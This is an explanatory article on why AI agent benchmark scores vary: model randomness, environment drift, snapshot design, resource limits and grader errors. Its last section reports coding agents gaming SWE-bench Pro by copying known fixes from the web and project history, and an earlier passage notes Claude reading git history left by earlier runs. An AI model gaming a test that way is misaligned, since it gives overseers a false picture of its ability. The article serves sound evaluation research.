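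Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the success to the broader search, which they say led to a more careful analysis. That's plausible, but one pair of runs can't establish it. Both runs found the right file, and the mistake that caused the failure came later, at a step that might also have gone differently. A proper test would restart many runs from the 94th token with each wording and compare the success rates. Early differences usually can't determine the outcome, since nearly all runs diverge early, yet Devstral-2 with nano-agent got the same result in all five runs on most scenarios.

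These figures come from open models doing one kind of work, and the exact numbers may not hold for other agents. Many commercial agents also shorten the conversation history during a run, which neither framework does, and this shortening might add variation. The problem persists with stronger models. The GPT-6 Astra agent described earlier succeeded on some runs and failed on others in about a quarter of its business scenarios.

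### Long office workflows

Longer work gives runs more opportunities to separate. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, tested agents on 106 workflows in real business software, most of which take over 100 steps. In one workflow, the agent had to approve an employee's expense claim in one application, record and pay the bill in another, and log the finished job in a third. The score is the weighted share of checks that the final state passes. Three models attempted this workflow three times each:

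| Run | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

On another workflow, a workplace grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.679, 0.214 and 0.000. Shi and colleagues attribute such swings to *bifurcation*, in which a small difference at certain points, such as an ambiguous form field, sends the agent down a path that uses up its limited steps. In one case an agent spent 50 steps on an unfamiliar part of a form.

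Every run started from an identical state, which rules out leftovers from earlier runs as a cause. The environment could still contribute, because pages may load, or background jobs may finish, at different moments in each run. But randomness in the model's choice of words is the likelier explanation for swings this large.

Shi and colleagues picked these workflows to illustrate the problem, so they aren't typical. Across the four models they ran repeatedly on the benchmark, taking the best of three runs raised the average score by about 8 points. The swings in the table are also differences in partial credit. None of the nine runs passed every check, so a pass-or-fail grader would have marked them all as failures.

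Long workflows also tend to have success probabilities far from both 0 and 1, even when each step is fairly reliable. Shi and colleagues calculate that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent checks would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. Real checks aren't independent, because one mistake often causes several failures, but small risks still accumulate over a long run.

### Computing resources

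Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that varied the computing resources available to agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent attempts by typing commands. Each run takes place in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic compared six allowances, from the benchmark's recommended amount to no limit, and kept the Claude model, agent software and tasks the same.

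Under the strictest setting, the system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of runs. The error rate fell to 2.1% with three times that amount and to 0.5% with no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Up to three times the memory allowance, the score didn't change significantly, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Between that point and no limit, errors fell by 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let agents use approaches that the limit had ruled out. In one statistics problem, some models begin by installing a large set of standard packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the run crashes before the agent has written any code.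 Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the work needs less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory.

### Random variation and fixed differences

Averaging over more rounds reduces random variation but doesn't remove the effect of a fixed difference in set-up. If the standard deviation between rounds is 1.5 points, the average of ten rounds has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the average of 100 rounds about 0.15. But if one agent has a tight memory limit and the other has none, the second agent's advantage will remain after 100 rounds. The memory limit changes the first agent's success probability, and extra rounds only give a more precise estimate of the changed value.

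The agent framework can affect scores far more than chance does. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a gap of almost 29 points, while scores with each framework varied by only one or two points between rounds.

Simulated customers cause both kinds of difference. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's 115 retail scenarios and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The standard deviations over three rounds were 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the gap is probably real, though three rounds is weak evidence.

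More rounds would measure that gap more precisely, but they wouldn't show which figure is closer to what real customers would experience. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench and found that the simulated users were more cooperative and more alike. Repeated runs with a simulated customer may therefore understate how much an agent's results vary with real people.

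Some fixed differences are easy to overlook. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of which cloud provider an agent would choose if the request didn't name one. The agent chose Microsoft's Azure, but the test had run under a user account called "azureuser", and that name appeared in every file path the agent saw. The evaluators couldn't tell whether the name had influenced the choice, and repeating the test under the same account wouldn't have helped. Microsoft also found that several models tended to choose different programming tools for the same job on Windows and Linux.

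The way an evaluator schedules runs can determine whether a difference is random or fixed. Anthropic has noticed, though not formally measured, that success rates change with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly. If one agent does all its runs on a quiet Sunday night and another on a Monday morning, the first gets a fixed advantage from the lighter server load. Spreading both agents' runs over several days makes the effect of server load random, so more runs can average it out.

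Repeating runs doesn't average out the effect of a memory limit or the choice of simulated customer, so an evaluator has to keep both the same for every agent in a comparison. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

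## What does a success rate mean when the environment changes between runs?

A success rate depends on both the agent and the states in which its runs begin. When the environment changes between runs, an evaluator could be measuring the chance of success from one fixed state or the average over all the states the system passes through, and these can be very different numbers. Pass@k and pass^k also depend on whether the k runs started from the same state or different ones, which can't be determined from pass@1.

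The problem is worst in a *live environment*, a running system whose state changes during and between runs, partly from causes other than the agent. In a real shop, other customers keep placing orders while the agent works on the kettle refund, and a nightly backup might slow the database until the refund tool stops responding.

### What the formulas assume

The counting formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that all runs of a scenario start from the same distribution of states and that the runs are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change another's chance of success. A perfect reset is the simplest way to satisfy the first assumption, because every run then starts from the same state.

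Write p(s) for the chance of success from a particular starting state s. If every run starts from s, pass^k is p(s)^k. If the starting state varies, there are two versions of pass^k:

- If all k runs share one randomly chosen state, pass^k is the average of p(s)^k over the states.
- If each run meets its own randomly chosen state, pass^k is the average of p(s), raised to the power k.

Pass@k has the same two versions, with the chance of failure in place of p(s).

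Suppose the agent has a 0.9 chance of refunding the kettle correctly when the shop's system is calm and a 0.1 chance when it is busy, and each condition holds half the time. If all three runs happen while the system is calm, at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time and all three succeed 72.9% of the time. If all three happen while it is busy, the figures are 27.1% and 0.1%. The first row of the table averages these two cases. In the second row, the condition is drawn separately for each run, so each run has a 0.5 chance of success regardless of the other runs' results.

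| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs in the same condition | 50% | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| Three runs, each in a fresh condition | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The mathematics is the same as for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard scenarios, because "calm" and "busy" are in effect two scenarios with the same name.

The relevant row depends on how the agent is used. An agent that retries a failed refund a minute later will probably meet the same condition, so the first row applies. The second row better fits a shop that receives the kettle request once a week.

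An evaluator can get either answer from the same data. For example, an agent might succeed in nine of ten runs in calm conditions and one of ten in busy conditions. Pooling all 20 runs gives a pass^3 of 10.5%, roughly the figure for runs that each face a fresh condition. Calculating pass^3 separately for each condition and averaging gives 35%, roughly the figure for runs that share a condition. Both calculations are valid, but the second requires a record of which runs shared a condition.

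If all the runs take place on one busy afternoon, the evaluator will find a success rate of about 10%, and another thousand runs that afternoon will give about the same result. Ten runs in a single randomly chosen condition estimate the 50% average across conditions with a standard error of 41 percentage points, and increasing that to a thousand runs only reduces the error to 40 points. If the condition is instead chosen afresh for each of the ten runs, the standard error is 16 points.

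### How runs come to depend on one another

A shared condition makes runs succeed or fail together, but pass@1 is still right on average. Leakage from one run to the next can link their results and also bias pass@1. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, for example, Claude read git history that gave later runs access to earlier runs' work.

Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of fixing a bug from a clean start, and a 0.9 chance if an earlier run has succeeded and left its solution where the agent can find it. Over two runs, both succeed 45% of the time, although the true pass^2 is 25%. The average success rate is 60%, although the true pass@1 is 50%. Pass@2 stays at 75%, because a second run has no working solution to copy if the first one failed. More runs increase the bias in pass@1, since later runs are more likely to find a finished solution.

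If five runs share a server and crash together when it runs out of memory, the evaluator has observed one memory shortage. Counting it as five separate agent failures exaggerates the evidence against the agent.

Inherited state can also make later work harder. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a benchmark in which an agent fixes a series of bugs in the same code. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when evaluators restored a correct copy of the code before each one, and 36.5% when the agents had to continue from the code their earlier fixes had produced. Both figures are valid, and which one applies depends on whether the agent receives a single bug in well-kept code or maintains the code for months.

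Evaluators can look for these problems by recording the order of the runs. If later runs succeed more often than first runs, something may be leaking from earlier runs into later ones. If successes and failures come in long streaks, the runs probably shared a condition that changed partway through.

### Snapshots that leave something out

To start every run from the same state, evaluators can save a copy of that state, called a *snapshot*, and restore it before each run. This works only if the snapshot contains everything that affects the run, and some of that is easy to miss.

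One such item is the position of a random-number stream. Software usually produces "random" numbers with a formula, and a starting value called the *seed* determines the whole sequence. A program takes the next number whenever it needs one, so the numbers it gets next depend on both the seed and how many it has already used.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether an environment restored from a snapshot behaves like the original. They took 24 states from AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark whose simulated tools can fail at random, and continued from each one with a fixed script instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. With the random tool failures switched off, restored copies behaved the same in every state they tried.

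They then switched the failures on, at a rate of 5% or 20%, and restored identical snapshots in several ways:

| How they restored the snapshots | States that diverged at a 5% failure rate | At a 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No seed, five copies compared with one another | 17 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Same seed, five copies compared with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Same seed, copy compared with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
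| Stream position saved too, copy compared with the live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The agreement in the second row is misleading. All five copies started at the same wrong place in the random sequence, so they agreed with one another but could still differ from the run they were supposed to reproduce. Having the right seed hardly helped, since the copies diverged from the live run in 38% and 83% of states, and unrelated random sequences would have given about 45% and 84%. An evaluator who only compares snapshot copies with one another would miss this, so at least one comparison has to be with a separately executed run.

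The practical harm is less clear. The experiment used a script that retried after tool failures, and the final grade was the same in every condition. An agent built on a language model might respond quite differently to an unexpected failure, but the experiment didn't measure that.

To estimate the success probability from a given state, an evaluator should give each run its own random numbers and restore everything else. If every run resumes from the same point in the random sequence, the same early tool calls will tend to fail in each of them. Exact replay is better for finding out whether a particular event caused a failure, because the evaluator can change that event while keeping the random numbers the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask researchers to state which of the two they need and to measure how well their restored states provide it.

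### ITBench and its live incidents

Researchers working on live systems asked early on what causes differences between runs. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) presents 94 scenarios from IT work, 42 of which concern *site reliability engineering*, the job of keeping online services running. These 42 scenarios cover 21 incidents, each presented once with records of individual user requests and once without.

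The incidents take place on Kubernetes, software that runs and restarts programs across a group of machines called a cluster. ITBench installs an application such as an online shop, starts monitoring it, and then introduces a fault, such as a network rule that blocks traffic to a service. The agent starts after the expected alert has fired, for example because of a high error rate. It receives the alert and can read the *telemetry* (logs, performance measurements and, in half the scenarios, request records). It has to identify the cause and then clear the alert. Afterwards, ITBench removes the fault and restores the system. Every run therefore has the same fault and the same alert, but the performance measurements can still differ.

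Jha and colleagues describe the agent and environment with three equations. Here s is the state, o is what the agent observes, a is its action and t counts the steps:

s_t = g(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

o_t = h(s_t)

a_t = f(o_t, given all earlier observations and actions)

After each action by the agent, the environment moves to a new state. The agent sees only part of that state and chooses its next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. This setup is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A run succeeds if the final state matches the goal.

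Taken literally, these equations leave no room for what the benchmark is about. They contain no chance, so two runs from the same state would be identical. They also contain no events from outside, whereas customers of a live shop keep sending requests while the model is writing its next command. The usual repair is to add a term:

s_t = g(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, w_t)

where w_t stands for traffic, background jobs and everything else that the agent doesn't control. A scenario's success probability is then an average over the starting states, over w and over the model's own randomness. Jha and colleagues define success as an average over scenarios only.

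In these experiments, ten runs of a scenario often gave mixed results. An agent built on GPT-4o, the best model tested in early 2025, diagnosed one scenario in 6 of 10 runs, another in 1 and a third in 8. Repairs were just as inconsistent, succeeding in 6, 2 and 5 of 10 runs on three scenarios. The exact counts are a little uncertain because the appendix differs from the main text. In the appendix, the first scenario has a diagnosis rate of about 80%, and GPT-4o can "reliably" repair the scenario that the main text lists at 2 in 10.

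### Did the telemetry cause the swings?

Jha and colleagues attribute the variation in the model's output to small changes in the telemetry, which alter the text that the model reads. Their example is a processor load that appears as 58% in one run and 71% in another. This explanation is plausible because they used temperature 0 and a fixed seed, so in principle the same input should have produced the same output.

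But their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the telemetry from that of the model's own randomness, which temperature 0 doesn't remove. Bjarnason and colleagues' coding runs varied at that setting without any live telemetry. The ITBench agent's tools also use other language models, for instance to turn a request in English into a Kubernetes command, and each of these could make two runs differ.

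Adding more runs, each on a newly installed system, wouldn't show how much the telemetry affects the agent's success. Suppose the agent succeeds in 60% of runs overall. The telemetry might fully determine the outcome, so that the agent always succeeds on 60% of installations and always fails on the rest. Or the telemetry might make no difference, so that the agent has a 60% chance of success on every installation. With only one run per installation, both explanations predict the same results, because each run is a single pass or fail with a 60% chance of passing.

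To test whether success depends on the starting telemetry or on what varies during the run, an experimenter could install the scenario ten times, take a snapshot of each installation when the alert fires, and start ten runs from each snapshot. Suppose the overall success rate is about 60%. If the starting telemetry fully determines the outcome, about six snapshots will have ten successes and the other four will have none. If it has no effect, most snapshots will have between three and nine successes. Results would probably fall somewhere in between.

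The variance of p between snapshots equals the chance that two runs from the same snapshot both succeed, minus the chance that two runs from different snapshots both succeed. In the calm/busy example, it is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. A single pass-or-fail result with a 50% success rate has a total variance of 0.25, so whether the environment is calm or busy accounts for 64% of the variation, and the remaining randomness accounts for 36%.

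For diagnosis, the snapshot can be a set of recorded files, because the agent only needs to read them. The telemetry is then the same in all ten runs, so any disagreement between them comes from the agent. Repair requires a snapshot that can be restarted, including its databases, queues and half-finished requests. Traffic after the restart will still differ between runs unless the evaluator controls it too.

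Researchers who work with simulators already use designs like this. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) evaluates game-playing agents in Craftax, a simulated survival game, on 1,024 starting worlds with ten runs from each. It averages the ten scores for each world, then calculates the uncertainty from the spread between those averages. This avoids treating the 10,240 runs as if each came from a different world.

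*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) also works with simulated worlds. It uses *generalizability theory*, a statistical method that psychologists developed for test scores, to estimate how much of the variation comes from each of training, the choice of map and chance during evaluation. Training more copies of the agent addresses the first source, using more maps the second, and running more evaluations the third. The share from each source differed between measures, and one common summary was mostly evaluation noise.

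It takes less compute to hold one source of variation fixed and repeat the other. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) describes a benchmark where a language model judges the runs, so both the agent and the judge can vary. Repeating everything three times gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points for agents built on two models. Repeating only the judging, on the same recorded runs, gave 0.95 and 0.79. The paper concludes that both sources of variation are small. The figures can't show which is larger, because there were only three repeats and the agent set-ups differed somewhat between the two tests. But they suggest that a good part of the agent's apparent inconsistency could come from the judge.

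### Ways to control the state

The most direct remedy is to build a new environment for every run. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) does this for 20 incidents in business software, including an online shop and a workplace chat system. Each run gets its own rented machine with a new Kubernetes cluster and fixed software versions. The agent's one-hour limit starts when the system is ready, so a slow installation doesn't use up its time.

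This prevents leakage between runs, but the system still changes because simulated users keep sending traffic. Fu and colleagues partly control for this by waiting, after the agent stops, until the traffic begins a new cycle. They then measure the service for three minutes, so every repair is tested during the same part of the cycle.

The method is fairly expensive. Each run needs a machine with eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory for up to about an hour. Model charges added an average of $0.81 to $6.27 per run, depending on which of the ten agents was used. Fu and colleagues made 3,000 runs in total but ran each agent only three times per scenario at each reasoning-effort setting, which they list as a limitation.

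A simulator takes work to build, but it then needs far less memory and time to run. *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) imitates 28 phone apps in a web browser and stores everything an agent can change as structured text. An evaluator can save a state, restore it in milliseconds or start many runs from copies of it. Each copy needs about 400 MB of memory and starts in about 3 seconds, compared with about 4.5 GB and 78 seconds for an Android emulator in the paper's tests.

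Real phone apps keep some of their state, such as balances and orders, on a company's servers, where an evaluator can't read, set or copy it. Nobody can take back a message or a bank transfer once it has gone through, either. A simulator avoids these problems by leaving out the company's servers, but it also leaves out any faults or delays they would have caused.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model in the simulator to test whether what it learned would be useful on real phones. On a selected set of 59 tasks, 95.1% of the improvement carried over. They call this an existence proof. The result is encouraging about training, but it doesn't establish that an agent with a 60% success rate in the simulator would have the same rate on a phone.

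An evaluator who can repeat a state exactly may still choose to vary it. Wu and colleagues ran the open models four times on each test problem, drawing new details each time. Their repeated runs therefore estimate an average success rate over starting states, which is probably closer to what a phone's owner cares about. The runs would be less useful for measuring how consistent an agent is from one particular state.

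*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead adds disturbances on purpose, in a benchmark of 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems. Besides the fault that the agent has to repair, the benchmark can inject "noises", such as an unrelated program that crashes and restarts by itself or a few lost network packets, on a schedule that the evaluator can set. The agent has to work out which symptoms belong to the real fault. A repair counts only if the fault is gone and the system has recovered, which the grader checks using measures such as the share of user requests that succeed.

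One SREGym problem shows how much a reset has to cover. The services in a hotel-booking application wait only 50 milliseconds for replies from each other, then retry up to 30 times. The application receives 3,000 requests per second, and a short burst of extra processor load makes the requests time out. The services all retry at once, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the burst has ended. The application has now collapsed, although its settings, code and incoming traffic are the same as when it was working. An evaluator who restored only the files and settings could start one run from the working state and the next from the collapsed one.

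The remaining option is to record an incident and let agents study the recording. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) turns ITBench-style incidents into 59 offline snapshots. Each contains alerts, logs, measurements, request records and a map of the system. The agent explores these files with ordinary shell commands, then names the components that caused the incident. Every agent gets three runs of each incident, all with the same files.

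Giving every run the same recorded telemetry removes drift completely, and the evaluator doesn't need to keep a cluster running. If an agent names the right component on one run and the wrong one on the next, the telemetry can't be the reason. Several recordings of the same incident would be enough to test Jha and colleagues' explanation. With one recording per incident, however, the score measures success from only one state, and the data from that moment could make the incident unusually easy or hard to diagnose.

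An agent working from a recording also can't test a repair, for example by restarting a service to see whether the errors stop. It can't wait for more data either. The original ITBench gives its agent a tool for waiting because an alert on a live system can clear briefly and then come back.

### Deterministic or live?

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue broadly for deterministic environments. They define these as environments where the same query gives consistent results, search results are ordered by their actual relevance, an independent source can confirm each answer, and replies arrive within a known time. They point out that many websites deliberately break these conditions, for instance by shuffling search results for variety. A person hardly notices, but an agent completing a long series of steps may go wrong at any of them.

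Ding and Wang illustrate this with a six-step purchase, in which small risks compound as they did in Shi and colleagues' twelve checks. If the environment responds correctly 90% of the time at each step, all six steps go right only 53% of the time. The calculation leaves out retries, so it underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices errors and recovers. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which runs the kind of online marketplace they want to see improved.

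Their argument is mainly about the systems in which agents will work, but determinism also helps evaluators by making comparisons fair. If an evaluator tests one agent while the shop is calm and an identical agent while it is busy, the two success rates will differ by about 80 points. Starting both agents from the same set of states removes that difference.

Ding and Wang caution that consistency isn't the same as correctness. An environment that always returns the same wrong price is perfectly repeatable. The same caution applies to evaluations. An evaluator who freezes the shop in its busy state can measure the agent's 10% success rate precisely, but won't learn how the agent performs during the calm half of the week.

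Live environments are useful because some of the work exists only there. In 1,638 of Fu and colleagues' runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but 672 of those runs still failed. In 340 of these failures, the only problem was that the service was still performing badly when the grader measured it, often because the fault had left a backlog or damaged records. In 782 of all 1,948 failures, the agent's change was in place when it declared the job done but didn't survive a restart or a recurrence of whatever had triggered the fault. A snapshot taken when the agent finished would have shown the correct setting in those 782 runs.

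Clark and colleagues argue that a clean, quiet system is also too easy. That seems right for real incidents, but if disturbances differ between runs, the evaluator needs more runs to measure the same agent equally well and can't easily tell whether a failure came from the agent or from bad luck. Setting the schedule of disturbances in advance, and using the same set of schedules for every agent, restores much of the benefit of a deterministic environment.

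It probably makes sense for most teams to use resettable or simulated environments while developing an agent, when they mainly compare versions, and to keep live tests for deciding whether to deploy it. The live tests should cover the conditions the agent will meet and keep the results for each condition separate. A shop that knows its agent succeeds 90% of the time in calm conditions and 10% in busy ones can calculate the average for any mix. If the real system is busy a third of the time, the agent will handle about 63% of requests correctly, even though an evaluation that was busy half the time gave 50%.

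## What happens to the score when the check of success is wrong?

A grader can pass a run that failed (a *false pass*) or fail a run that succeeded (a *false failure*). If these mistakes occur at random across runs, pass@k and pass^k magnify them, and an error rate of 2% can change a score by 33 percentage points. If the mistakes are specific to certain scenarios, extra runs neither magnify them nor average them out. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found faulty scenarios in several of the most widely used benchmarks.

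### How a final-state grader works

A final-state grader checks what a run has changed. The success criterion for the kettle refund requires the right item, the right amount, the right card and, to catch side effects, no other change to the database.

In the notation of Li and colleagues, each check c_i equals 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the verdict is their product:

V = c_1 × c_2 × … × c_m

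A run passes only if all m checks hold. This rule makes sense for refunds, because refunding the right amount to the wrong card doesn't help the customer. But it also means that one faulty check can fail a correct run. If a grader has six checks and each wrongly fails 1% of correct runs, independently of the others, about 6% of correct runs will fail.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives three rules for such graders. The target should include every state that a successful run could produce, or the grader will fail valid solutions. The grader should inspect parts of the environment that should not change, or it will miss side effects. The target should be complex enough that a trivial change is unlikely to match it.

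Some graders don't read the final state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) notes that MedAgentBench, a medical benchmark, grades a change to a record by the request the agent sent, without reading the record afterwards. In the shop, a grader like that would pass a refund request that the payment system had lost.

### What the final state can't show

If the agent refunds the kettle correctly but also emails the customer's address to a stranger, a grader that checks only the shop's database will pass the run. The final state also may not show that the agent skipped a confirmation. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this gap in τ-bench, and it remains in the successor, *τ²-bench*. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined 1,368 retail runs and found two that received full marks even though the agent had changed an address without asking first.

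*Agentic Commerce World* (2026) points out that a grader can't pass a good run and fail a bad one if the two look identical in the evidence it receives. A cleverer check of the same database therefore wouldn't help. The grader needs more evidence, such as the sequence of actions.

False failures often come from solutions that the scenario's author didn't foresee. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench scenario in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The customer got a better result than the scenario's author had planned, but the grader marked the run as a failure.

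Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, estimated how common such errors are. They took 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed all of the runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them. They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the job, and in 4.7% the scenario was broken. In one scenario, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The error rate ranged from none of 24 runs on one benchmark to five of 23 on another, but these samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it gives no estimate of false passes.

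### Random errors grow with k

Write a for the chance that the grader passes a failed run and b for the chance that it fails a successful one. An agent with success probability p is then recorded as successful with probability

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If the errors are independent from run to run, the evaluator's pass@k and pass^k estimate 1 − (1 − q)^k and q^k, with q in place of p. The table shows one agent that always fails and one that always succeeds, so their true scores are 0% and 100% for every k. Each has a grader that makes one kind of mistake 2% of the time.

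| k | pass@k of an agent that never succeeds (2% false passes) | pass^k of an agent that always succeeds (2% false failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 66.8% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 13.3% |

A single false pass among the k runs makes a scenario count as a success under pass@k, while a single false failure makes it count as a failure under pass^k. False failures have little effect on pass@k, and false passes have little effect on pass^k. For example, a perfect agent's pass@20 stays at almost exactly 100%, because the grader would have to fail all 20 correct runs to lower it. The main concern when reporting pass@k is therefore false passes on hard scenarios, and for pass^k it is false failures on easy ones.

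If a and b are known, we can solve the equation for p:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

In practice, the false-pass rate a is difficult to measure precisely enough. Suppose an evaluator reads 100 failed runs and finds that the grader marked all of them as failures. The true rate could still be about 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which would give an agent that never succeeds a pass@20 of about 45%.

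### Errors that belong to a scenario

Many grading errors recur whenever the agent attempts the same scenario. Suppose the grader passes every run on 2% of the scenarios and makes no mistakes on the rest. An agent that never succeeds then scores 2% on pass@1, pass@20 and pass^20. Its pass@20 is far more accurate than the 33% it would get if each run independently had a 2% chance of being wrongly passed. But, as with a tight memory limit, more runs don't remove the error.

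A faulty check can also make an agent that does nothing look reliable. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of τ-bench's airline scenarios and 6% of its retail ones involve a request that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome in these scenarios is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty replies passes them all. Because it does the same thing every time, its airline score is 38% on both pass@k and pass^k, for any k. That is higher than the GPT-4o agent's airline pass@1 of 35.2%, and the gap in pass^k can only widen as k increases.

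An evaluator can find this problem with little effort by first scoring an agent that does nothing. Scenarios that the do-nothing agent passes need a further check, such as whether the tested agent looked up the ticket and explained the refusal.

Scenarios can also break after publication. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome browser scenarios in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, no longer worked because websites had changed. The broken scenarios lowered one agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 percentage points.

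### A grader that overwrote the evidence

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced a large error to the way τ-bench's grader handled the database. The grader takes a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it. It then resets the database, carries out the reference solution and compares the two fingerprints, but never restores the agent's version.

The benchmark's own score is unaffected, because the grader takes a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it, before the reset. But Chen's software scored each run a second time, after the conversation had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the grader compared the reference solution with itself, and even a run in which the agent only said goodbye passed the database check.

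Chen ran four agents on 30 retail scenarios, varying the language and the model that played the customer, for a total of 4,320 runs. To correct the scores, Chen repeated every recorded tool call on a clean database. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals exactly, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful. The corrected success rate was 65.5%, down from 94.3%. The grader had wrongly passed 1,244 of the 1,491 failed runs, and no run changed from failure to success.

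The error also distorted the comparison between agents:

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The difference between the first two agents' original scores was within the margin of error. After correction, Qwen3.7-Plus led by 8.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6). Thousands of runs hadn't revealed the fault, but scoring one run and then checking whether the database had changed would have.

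Chen recommends that check, along with testing the grader on runs whose correct verdict is known. To evaluate eight such checks, Chen broke graders in 21 ways across three test settings. The checks caught 54 of the 57 combinations in which the broken grader demonstrably behaved differently. They missed a grader that hid its own crashes and, in a separate test, one that accepted a wrong number because it contained the right digits.

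### Broken scenarios in coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks usually grade the final state of the code by running tests that the agent can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

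The most common fault was that tests required details missing from the problem description. One problem involves changing how a tool reads Python code, but its tests import a function called "get_annotation", so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. The tests for another problem cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged problems and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public problems). In a separate review, with five engineers per problem, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share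 may be higher, since nobody reviewed the 445 problems that the filter didn't flag.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the problems are sound, agents must be passing some of the broken ones. Sometimes the tests check too little and an incomplete fix passes, and sometimes the model may remember the answer from training. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the problem didn't, along with the software version that introduced it.

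A smaller study by Datacurve, which publishes a competing benchmark, measured both kinds of error. It ran ten agents three times each on 30 SWE-bench Pro problems and used a language model to judge whether the code worked. According to VentureBeat, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. If those rejections were independent across runs, a perfect agent's pass^20 would be 0.4%. If the tests instead rejected every correct solution to 24% of the problems and none to the rest, it would be 76%. OpenAI's findings suggest that the true figure is much closer to 76%, because an overly strict test tends to reject the same solution every time.

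### Agents that looked up the answer

SWE-bench Pro's problems come from real projects, so the fixes for many of them are already public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which sells a coding agent, checked 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 for signs that the agent had looked up the fix. A second model, which wasn't told whether each run had passed, read the transcripts and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The agent had mostly found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's change history, which came with the problem.

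Cursor then removed the change history and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the history.

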